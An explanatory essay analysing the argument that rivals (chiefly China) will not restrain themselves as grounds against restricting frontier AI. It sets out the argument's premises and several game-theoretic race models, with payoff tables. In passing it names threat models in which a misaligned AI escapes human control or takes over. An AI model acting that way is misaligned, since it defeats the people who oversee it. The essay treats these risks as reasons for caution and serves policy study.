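# The argument that rivals will not restrain themselves, as a reason against restricting frontier AI development

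## What the argument claims

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the governments that could regulate them regularly face calls for more testing, a slowdown or a halt. A common reply is the rival-conduct argument, which is that one party should not restrict its AI development because its rivals will not restrict theirs. The rival may be another company, but in American politics it is usually China.

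Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, made this argument in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow the pace of progress, and the heads of some competing companies agreed. The next day Johnson told CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development, according to *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026). Two days later he told reporters that there could be no moratorium on AI, because "then we will lose our edge to China", according to *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (Reuters, 2026).

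Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the administration's dealings with China on AI, said on 8 September, before Amodei's essay came out, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). A week later, after the call for a slowdown had become public, he told a House committee that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this" (quoted in Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*).

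### The forms of the argument

These statements sound alike, but they support different conclusions.

Johnson and Bessent both made the argument about countries but declined to make it about companies. Johnson said of the AI companies that "if they want to slow it down, they should". *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent said on 21 September that the labs "can slow down any time they want to". A company head could reply with the same argument, that a lab that slows down alone loses customers and staff to a lab that does not. A voluntary slowdown by every American lab would also shrink the lead over China by just as much as one ordered by Congress, so the two men's position makes sense only if voluntary slowing would be slight, or easy to reverse once China got close.

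The difference between companies and countries matters because a government can bind all the companies in its territory at once, while no authority can bind both the United States and China in that way. Real cases can combine the two kinds of rivalry. Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, observed races strictly between companies, between companies backed by states, and directly between states. A lab that asks the US government to exempt it from a rule because of China is using the argument about countries to serve a company's interests.

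Bessent's remark about pausing is also closest to a claim that restraint is *futile*, because stopping in the United States achieves nothing if the work continues elsewhere. On the same day he claimed that restraint is *dangerous*. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said, according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. The futility claim is strongest for harms that cross borders, such as an AI system escaping human control, which threatens everyone regardless of who built it. The claim is weak for domestic harms. A rule that makes an American company test its medical chatbot protects American patients whatever a lab in Hangzhou does.

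The danger claim compares two bad outcomes. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI system acts as its makers intend. The futility and danger claims can conflict. If nobody can control the most advanced systems, a Chinese developer gains nothing by building them first.

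People use the argument against restrictions of different sizes. Johnson used it to reject a halt. Phifer (2026), in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, reported that on CNN Johnson had urged colleagues to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium". But in his statement of 15 September, Johnson also asked for independent auditors and for transparency from developers. Others use the argument against much smaller restrictions. Arbel and Tokson cite Senator Ted Cruz, who used it against "European style regulations", and lobbyists who wanted a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI and used advertisements warning that China must not get the upper hand. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that OpenAI has invoked the race with China against rules on the use of copyrighted material.

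A six-month halt delays a developer by up to six months, while a two-week safety test delays it by at most two weeks, and not at all if the developer would have run the test anyway. So an argument strong enough to rule out the halt may not rule out the test. Bessent seems to accept something like this in practice. At the September hearing he wanted the labs to stay legally liable for what they build, which he called "the best way to guarantee safety", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Fear of lawsuits also slows a careful company, and he evidently did not think that this would give China the lead.

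### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The rival will continue.
2. The rival's pace does not depend on ours.
3. The restriction would cost a lead that matters.
4. Falling behind is worse than the risk that the restriction would avoid.
5. No arrangement can bind both sides.

Therefore we should not restrict our own development.

Few speakers state all five premises. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts an argument from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that comes fairly close. The institute pointed out that Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. It concluded that a moratorium by one side alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Wu's announcement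 is evidence for premise 1, and the institute's conclusion is premise 3. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, supplied the rest of the case in a 2024 essay. He wrote that a few months' delay could mean falling behind for good, and that a treaty would be unstable because "breakout" is too easy. Each side would be tempted to sprint and would know that the other was tempted too.

The conclusion follows only if every premise holds. If the rival is going to stop anyway, we lose no lead by stopping. If the rival's pace depends on ours, perhaps because it copies our models or hurries out of fear of us, then a restriction slows both sides and the gap may barely change. If the restriction sets us back only a few days, or the lead we give up has no real use, the loss is small. If falling behind is bad but the accident would be worse, the restriction is still worthwhile. And if some arrangement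 could bind both sides, the right response is to seek it. In each of these cases, the rival's conduct is no longer a reason against the restriction, though the restriction may still be unwise because it is badly drafted or does nothing for safety.

The futility form is an exception because it doesn't need premise 4. Someone with no opinion on whether a Chinese lead would be worse than an AI accident can still argue that the accident will happen regardless. But this version depends more heavily on premises 1 and 2, since restraint is useful if a rival slows even partly in response. It also still needs premise 3, or some other drawback to restriction, because a pointless restriction with no drawbacks would be harmless.

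*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) uses an example to show how the premises interact. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence if the United States holds back. It considers that outcome equally bad whether or not China keeps control. The United States therefore goes ahead, because the 10% risk is lower than the 20% risk of holding back.

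The 20% is the chance of a Chinese superintelligence *after* American restraint. If restraint or an agreement brought that figure below 10%, holding back would be the better choice. Treating Chinese domination as equally bad as a loss of control is the strongest form of premise 4. If domination is instead a third as bad, and China would also run a 10% risk of losing control, the 20 points split into 2 for loss of control and 18 for domination. The 18 count as 6, for a total of 8, which is less than 10, so the United States should hold back. The physicist Arthur Compton went much further when he discussed the fear that the first atomic test might burn off the atmosphere. He said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that chance.

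Saying "China won't pause" amounts to raising China's probability from 20% to 100%. Control then fails with a probability of 10% whether or not the United States holds back. This is the futility form of the argument, in which it no longer matters how bad domination would be.

Much depends on how literally one takes the first premise, because "continue" can mean either that a rival keeps working at its own pace or that it is racing to get there first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Bessent could accept that and still be right that China won't pause, but a pause would then put the lead at much less risk than his language suggests.

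Neither official treats premise 5 as absolute. Johnson rejected a transnational agency for AI but expected President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, to "make commitments to one another". By November Bessent was describing a dialogue with Beijing in which the two governments would share practices for testing models and communicate about serious incidents. The dialogue included no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

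### Two games

People who make the argument often call the situation a prisoner's dilemma. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, where it has an exact meaning. The prisoner's dilemma is easy to confuse with a different game in which the same claim about a rival has different implications.

Two sides, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or continue. Each pair of choices gives each side a payoff, a number for how good that side considers the result. A *best reply* is the choice that gives a side the highest payoff, given what the other does. An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices in which each is a best reply to the other, so neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Roussel and colleagues illustrate this with two friends who have different favorite coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting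 at either shop is an equilibrium, and the friends cannot work out from game theory alone which one to go to.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give numbers for both games, and warn that only their order means much. In each cell A's payoff comes first. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which they take to be the picture in the minds of people who favor racing:

| | B holds back | B continues |
|---|---|---|
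| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by continuing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is for both to continue and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both held back.

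In this game, B's refusal to stop is reason enough for A to continue, but A would also continue if B promised to stop and A believed the promise. Only a change in the payoffs would alter this. Suppose an agreement imposed a penalty of 2 points for continuing while the other side holds back. The payoff for doing so would fall from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 from joint restraint, so joint restraint would become an equilibrium.

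The assurance game, also called a stag hunt, looks like this:

| | B holds back | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B continues, A should still continue, which gives it 1 instead of 0. But if B holds back, A now does better by holding back as well, which gives it 5 instead of 3. There are two equilibria, one where both sides hold back and one where both continue, and both sides prefer the first.

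In this game, "they will not stop" is a belief about the other side. If it is true, A should continue, but if it is false, continuing gives up the better outcome. Let *p* be the probability that B holds back. Holding back gives A an average of 5*p*, and continuing gives 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should hold back when *p* is above one third. Katzke and Futerman use a version in which each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. The threshold in that version is only one ninth. In the prisoner's dilemma above, no value of *p* is high enough to make holding back the better choice.

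The belief can also be self-fulfilling. B reasons the same way about A, so when either side announces that the other will never stop, it gives the other a reason to continue. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no rival is certain to race whatever other countries do, and that a country which refrains from racing makes its opponent substantially less likely to race. They take no position on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race.

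Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get from one table to the other by lowering the payoffs for racing, because of the risk of catastrophe and because a lead may not bring dominance, and by raising the payoff for joint restraint. An advocate of racing will dispute each of these changes. Which table is closer to the truth depends on whether A would rather continue alone than have both sides hold back. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, gives a formula for this. If *W* is the value of winning, *D* the harm if the winner loses control of its AI, and *q* the chance of that happening, then building alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, and joint restraint is worth 0. The game is therefore an assurance game once *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). For someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%.

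The harm of *losing* the race does not appear in that formula, so however bad a Chinese victory would be, it cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does raise how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before it holds back itself, which is the best argument for Bessent's "no day after tomorrow". If the 0 in the second table becomes −5 and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold rises from one third to three quarters. Few people in Washington would put China's probability of holding back that high.

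### Constraint and deflection

Both tables contain a *collective-action constraint*, meaning that each party would prefer that all hold back, but none gains by holding back alone while the others continue. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find a problem of this kind both among firms and among countries. Two countries can reach a point where neither can change course alone without losing out, though both would gain by changing together. A party that would rather race than see everyone stop has no collective-action problem, and its rival's conduct is not the reason it continues.

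*Deflection* is the use of the argument where its premises do not support the conclusion, or where the speaker would keep the conclusion even if the premises were shown to be false. A lobbyist who uses the case against a six-month halt to oppose a two-week test is deflecting in the first way. A politician who would oppose any AI law even after Beijing had signed a treaty is deflecting in the second, which may be hard to detect. Arbel and Tokson suspect that talk of a race gives a "convenient alibi" to labs that neglect safety.

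The argument can describe a real constraint and also be used to deflect, because a constraint is a fact about the situation and deflection is a way of using the argument. An official can sincerely believe that China will never hold back and be mistaken, and a company that says its competitors would ignore a voluntary limit can be right even if it says so because it dislikes the limit. Bloomberg's report suggests that Bessent's warning on 8 September was partly aimed at Americans who did not want data centers near their homes. That may explain why he spoke when he did, but it is not evidence about whether China would pause.

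Chinese commentators have treated the American calls for a slowdown with the same suspicion. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, told the state-owned newspaper Global Times that no company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reports this as a charge of bad faith. The remark also accurately describes the preferences in the first table, where each side's best result is to continue while the other holds back. Companies with those preferences could honestly call for a joint slowdown, but each would still keep running until a law or an enforceable agreement bound them all.

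## Models in which rivalry drives down safety

In the two games above, each side can only hold back or continue. A developer that continues must also decide how careful to be, and most formal models of AI races are about that decision. These models can also be used to quantify premise 4, the claim that falling behind is worse than the risk a restriction would avoid.

### A race in which safety costs speed

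Several later models build on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which the journal *AI and Society* published in 2016. It models teams racing to build an AI. Each team starts with a capability *c*, which stands for its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. Whatever precautions the losers took, the winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

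Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*, or how much the team minds the rival's safe victory. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and picks safety *s*. If the follower stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s* and is then worth 1 − *e* to the follower, whose average payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is also roughly its average payoff if it does so. It prefers to stay behind as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, which rearranges to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader picks the highest safety at which it still wins, which is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater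 than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which would be worth 0.2 to it. Staying behind is worth the same amount, half of 0.4. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. The leader wins in both cases, and it runs the risk only because the follower would otherwise overtake it.

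The model supports the rival-conduct argument up to a point. When the teams are level, Δ is 0 and so is safety, however mild the enmity. But a leader can use its lead to take precautions and still win, even against a rival that will never stop. In this model, a politician would therefore be wrong to say that the country is ahead but can't take any precautions without losing. However, nobody knows how to convert a lead of 0.2 into months, and the model gives the teams no option to stop, so somebody always builds the AI.

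*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge by every team to give away part of the prize if it wins. Losing then hurts less, which has the same effect on safety as lower enmity. Suppose the winner gives half the prize to causes that the teams like nearly as much as their own profits (they count the prize going to these causes as 20% as bad as a disaster). An enmity of 0.5 then works like one of 0.28, and a lead of 0.2 supports a safety level of 0.72 instead of 0.4.

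### More teams, more information and more luck

Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for the chance of disaster with any number of teams, depending on what the teams know. The table applies these formulas to a case where each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

| Chance of disaster | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
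|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No team knows any capability** | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| **Each team knows only its own** | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| **Every team knows all of them** | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in this model, mainly because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. This does not hold when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

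Surprisingly, disaster is least likely when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities, because they can't tell whether a rival is close. Whether disaster is more likely when teams know all capabilities or only their own depends on enmity and on how much capability matters. For example, if capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5 and enmity is 0.5, two teams face a 78% chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability, and 67% when each also knows the other's.

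Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) thought it unrealistic that the higher score always wins, so in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* they added luck. In their model, a state's chance of winning rises smoothly with its lead in score, at a rate they call decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and an 88% chance when it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly raises the chance of winning.

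The case for keeping rivals ignorant of each other's capabilities is also weaker when luck helps decide who wins. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are nearly level and cut safety drastically, or that they are far apart and can relax. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first unless the race is highly decisive, so in most races public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. Their example is the atomic bomb, which Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to support had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

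It's unclear which kind of race AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers must search widely for something that works. Frontier models have so far looked more like the first case. But if superintelligence needs ideas nobody has had yet, luck will matter more.

### Laggards, imitators and crowded markets

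In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a bigger lead never makes the winner less safe. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe dispute this in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where states can deploy a risky technology at once or wait until they understand it better. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't gamble unless it catches up. But a capable laggard that badly wants to win will gamble even while behind, and the shared risk then falls if it catches up. A country that widens its lead over a bitter and capable rival may therefore increase the danger to itself. They also find that some of the benefit of safety research can be lost, because states become more willing to use the riskier versions of a technology.

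In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han and colleagues dropped the assumption that teams calculate their best reply and used an evolutionary model, in which teams copy whatever has worked well for others. In each of the race's many rounds, a team either follows safety precautions or skips them. A team that skips them moves faster and takes a larger share of the income from AI products sold during the race. In the model as described in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), the chance of disaster grows with the number of times the winner skipped precautions.

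In Han and colleagues' model, a careless team that is one and a half times as fast as a careful rival takes 60% of each round's income, compared with 50% if it were careful too. If outsiders discover its unsafe work, it earns nothing that round. At these speeds, a careless team earns less per round on average than a careful one once the chance of discovery exceeds one in six, although the prize for finishing first may still tempt it to be careless. Inspections can therefore make a rival more careful even if it has promised nothing. According to Bova and colleagues, firms in these models often ignore safety norms without such incentives. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests a race of this kind on human players.

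*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across most cognitive tasks. When the same resources are split among more companies, each spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Beyond a critical market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. They do so "because other firms are racing", Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, and a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

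This model is the best defense for a company that complains about competitive pressure, but it also undermines premise 2, because competitors in the model slow down too if one company can credibly commit to going slower and spending more on safety. Limits on resources always delay AGI in the model, but in a market with few companies they can also make it more dangerous, because the companies have less to spend on safety.

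Competition is also only part of the reason a lab might take too much risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into competition, impatience, and the harm that falls on others. A lab with no competitors would still want its profits early and would still bear only some of the harm from a disaster.

### A race that both sides would rather not run

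The bleakest of these models is in Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026). Two states can each deploy AGI. The one that deploys first pays a cost *I* and, with probability π, gets a safe AGI worth *V*. With probability 1 − π the AGI is misaligned and both states suffer a loss *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
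- letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. The state deploys whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose π is 0.8, *D* is 100, *I* is 10 and *V* is 25. Deploying first is worth −10 and letting the rival deploy is worth −20, so each state tries to deploy first, though both would prefer that nobody did. A state deploys once *V* exceeds 12.5, but it gains from deploying only when *V* exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If *D* rises to 1,000, the upper limit rises to 262.5 but the lower limit stays at 12.5, so a worse disaster widens the region without deterring either state.

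The result depends on the assumption, in the second payoff, that the rival is certain to deploy and has the same chance of causing a disaster. This is premises 1 and 2 in their strictest form. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war does discourage a first strike. The size of the disaster stops mattering only if the rival is certain to deploy. If there is only a 50% chance that the rival deploys when a state holds back, holding back is worth −10, the same as deploying when *V* is 25. With *D* at 1,000, even a 10% chance that the rival holds back triples the *V* above which a state deploys, from 12.5 to 37.5.

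Tan answers that a race already under way differs from a decision about whether to start one. Abraham and colleagues found that joint restraint can be stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first, and Tan thinks this result applies before a race starts. The distinction is fair, but a race can be under way without either side being certain to finish it. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also models a race in progress, and in its model a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing.

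In Tan's model, each side may also race because it thinks itself the more careful one. If we think our AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and the rival's with probability 0.7, letting the rival go first carries an extra expected loss of 10 when *D* is 100. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". In this example it fully offsets the downside of deploying, so we would deploy for any prize at all. The premium grows with the fear of disaster. A rival may also believe that its own AGI is the safer one, in which case at least one side is wrong.

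One of Tan's remedies is to make the developer legally liable, because a penalty that falls only on the first to deploy doesn't cancel out. In the two-state version, the penalty must be at least 2*D*. Tan concedes that no court could collect after an existential disaster but thinks the threat of liability would still deter developers. That seems doubtful for the worst outcomes, though liability could deter companies from risking smaller accidents that they would survive.

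### Which payoff makes it a prisoner's dilemma

The dispute over whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma can be narrowed to four numbers. The two payoff tables given earlier show the start and end of a revision that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make in stages. This table adds the steps in between and shows one side's payoffs.

| Outcome for one side | Ascribed to advocates of racing | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting that a win brings dominance | After counting the gains from cooperation |
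|---|---|---|---|---|
| **It continues alone** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **Both hold back** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| **Both continue** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **It holds back alone** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They lower the payoff for a joint race from 2 to 1 because they see several separate routes to catastrophe. For example, a misaligned AI could take over, or a state that expected to lose could start a preventive war. They also worry that AI could help one country find another's nuclear submarines, which would make a first strike more tempting. But the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, since continuing pays more whatever the other side does. So a person can agree that a race would be dreadful and still conclude that their country has to take part.

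The payoff for continuing alone depends on whether the winner would dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think dominance would require a long lead, which would be hard to keep. Rivals can steal a model, train their own on its outputs, or sabotage the data centers. Advocates of racing reply that AI may soon speed up AI research itself, so that a short lead quickly becomes a long one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen but argue that such rapid progress would make it harder for the winner to stay in control.

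Lowering this entry from 4 to 3 only creates a tie. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but a side with even slight doubt about its rival's restraint would still do better to race. The game becomes an assurance game only with the last change, which raises the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 5.

Advocates of racing have a serious objection to slowing down [5]. A slowdown delays medical and economic benefits, and it may not improve safety much if researchers need more capable systems to study or to help with their work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that when development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long with the systems at each level of capability. They also point out that technical research can't settle matters such as a treaty between the United States and China, which take time however good the AI is.

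None of this directly tests premise 4. For a side that is sure its rival will continue, premise 4 depends on whether it does better by continuing too than by holding back alone. In every column it does, with a payoff of 1 or 2 points rather than 0. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. If so, the payoff for a joint race could fall below 0, in which case a country should hold back even when its rival is certain to continue.

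### When a moratorium is in a country's own interest

Roussel and colleagues calculated how bad a disaster has to be for that to happen. In their model, two countries each choose between a pause, which is completely safe, and a race, which gives the winner's AI a 15% chance of catastrophe. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. Racing makes a country faster, and luck plays a part in who wins. Their formulas give these chances for two equally capable countries when luck plays only a small part:

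| | We win safely | The rival wins safely | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| **Only we race** | 70% | 18% | 12% |
| **Only the rival races** | 18% | 70% | 12% |
| **Both race** | 42.5% | 42.5% | 15% |

If the rival races, pausing reduces our chance of a safe win from 42.5% to 18%, but reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 12%. This is the best formal support for premise 4 in any of these models. An equally capable rival that is sure to race will probably win if we pause, and will run almost the same risk of catastrophe.

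If the rival pauses, breaking the pause raises our chance of a safe win by 20 percentage points but also raises the chance of catastrophe by 12, a much worse trade-off. Roussel and colleagues weigh the two using *C*, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe win. The table gives the value of *C* above which a country should pause, and its first row matches the chances above.

| Two equally capable countries | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
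|---|---|---|
| **Little luck, winner takes all, 15% risk** | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **Twice as much uncertainty** | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| **Loser keeps 30% of the benefit** | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| **5% risk from racing** | 2.9 | 5.2 |

In the first row, a country that thinks catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good will race whatever its rival does. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the countries are in an assurance game, so each should pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each should pause whatever the other does. A ratio of 8.9 may not seem high to someone who takes "catastrophe" to mean human extinction, but it is much harder to reach for someone who has in mind a severe but recoverable accident.

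A lead changes these figures a great deal. Suppose one country is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both are equally careful, and everything else is as in the first row. That country should pause once *C* exceeds about 1.4, even if its rival races. The laggard will take advantage of that pause until *C* reaches about 3.6, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Above 3.6, both countries pause. Rendall and colleagues note that President Trump insists "we are leading China". If he is right and the lead is this large, the neck-and-neck figure of 8.9 does not apply to the United States.

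A small restriction is also easier to justify than a full pause. When two evenly matched countries are both racing, the same formulas give a threshold of about 3.3 for a slight increase in one country's safety, well below the 8.9 for a full pause. The higher figure therefore can't be used against a short safety test. Roussel and colleagues did not model a middle course, although they suspect that one would be rational in some circumstances.

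The model's "moratorium" is a delay until the technology is safe, which is what many campaigners ask for. When both countries pause, one of them still ends up with a safe superintelligence, and each has an even chance of being that country. A permanent ban would deny superintelligence to both, so they would have less reason to accept it.

### If the rival's victory is itself a catastrophe

Advocates of racing can object that all these models understate how bad losing could be. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, where a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's success. Roussel and colleagues never give the loser less than 0. Yet the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, calls Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". An authoritarian state with unbeatable AI might abolish free elections everywhere and keep its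 own population, and others, under permanent surveillance. If such a regime could never be overthrown, there would be no second chance, which is also what makes extinction so bad.

This objection concerns the payoff for holding back alone, and it is a serious one. If a rival's victory is as bad as our own would be good, the thresholds in the first row rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to 4.2 and 18.7. The lower threshold rises too because a joint pause in this model still leaves the rival an even chance of winning. In the simpler comparison in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, nobody wins under joint restraint, so the harm of losing drops out of the calculation.

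Suppose someone cares little about the prize and wants only to avoid both domination and loss of control. Between evenly matched rivals, that person should keep to a joint pause if loss of control is more than 2.6 times as bad as domination, but should pause alone only if it is about ten times as bad. For the country with the 88% lead, the threshold for pausing alone is 2.4. Someone who thinks loss of control is three times as bad as domination would therefore support a joint pause between equals and a pause by the leader alone, but not a pause by just one of two equals. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad would race in all three cases.

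Racing still leaves a danger of domination. In a race between equals, the rival wins safely 42.5% of the time, and Rendall and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees an American victory. The race may also do harm before anyone wins. *Who's Driving?* (Young 2025) suggests that the fight for control of AGI could be a greater near-term danger than misaligned AGI. The payoffs in Roussel and colleagues' model leave out any war that breaks out during the race. If a race between nuclear powers makes such a war more likely, the true thresholds for holding back are lower than these figures, unless a country that falls behind is just as likely to be attacked.

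## Models in which rivals restrain each other

In most of the models above, each side decides once how careful to be, or whether to take part at all. Real developers can change course every month, and they can see at least some of what their rivals do. A company can therefore slow down as long as its rival does too, and speed up again if the rival doesn't. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, soon after Amodei's call for a slowdown, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two profit-seeking firms would keep up such restraint without a government to enforce it.

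### A race against a moving safety line

Each firm chooses a speed of development from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety line, which represents the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the line. When its capability is above the line, a disaster can strike at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits.

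The risk depends only on the leading firm. If the leader is above the safety line and pauses, it remains dangerous until safety catches up. A follower below the line adds no danger, however fast it develops. A firm *races* when it develops at full speed and *paces* when it develops at speed *g*, which keeps it level with the safety line.

A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β. The firm discounts future profits at a rate *r*. The model has no finish line and no prize for reaching any level of capability first.

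The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, may rise as the leader gets further above the safety line. Fudenberg and Koh summarize any such pattern with one number, the *effective hazard*, which is the constant hazard that would make a race from the safety line worth as much to the firms as the actual pattern does.

Their main theorem compares the effective hazard with two cutoffs. Suppose α is 2, β is 1, *r* is 3 and *g* is 0.5. A firm that slows from full speed to the speed of safety escapes the hazard but gives up 0.5 units of capability per unit of time, which costs it 1.0 in profit growth. This cost of slowing alone is the upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)α. If its rival slows as well, the firm gets 0.5 of that back, because the rival takes less of its business. The remaining cost of 0.5 is the lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(α − β).

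If the hazard is constant, pacing together is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)), and racing together is worth 1/(*r* − α + β + hazard). The table gives these values per unit of current profit. The "slows alone" column gives the value for a firm that starts on the line with a lead of 0.1, paces until its rival catches up, and then races because the rival never slowed.

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Leader slows alone | What can last |
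|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.389 | Racing only |
| **0.9** | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.340 | Racing or pacing |
| **1.2** | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.322 | Pacing, but not universal racing |

At a hazard of 0.3, both firms would rather race together than pace together. They have no collective-action problem, and a chief executive who promised to slow down if competitors did would be misjudging the company's own interests. Yet if both firms keep racing at this hazard, disaster is certain eventually and takes 3.3 units of time on average. The firms accept this because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also counted the harm to everyone else would be more willing to pace. These two firms would choose to race even if they could easily cooperate, which gives a government a reason to restrict them.

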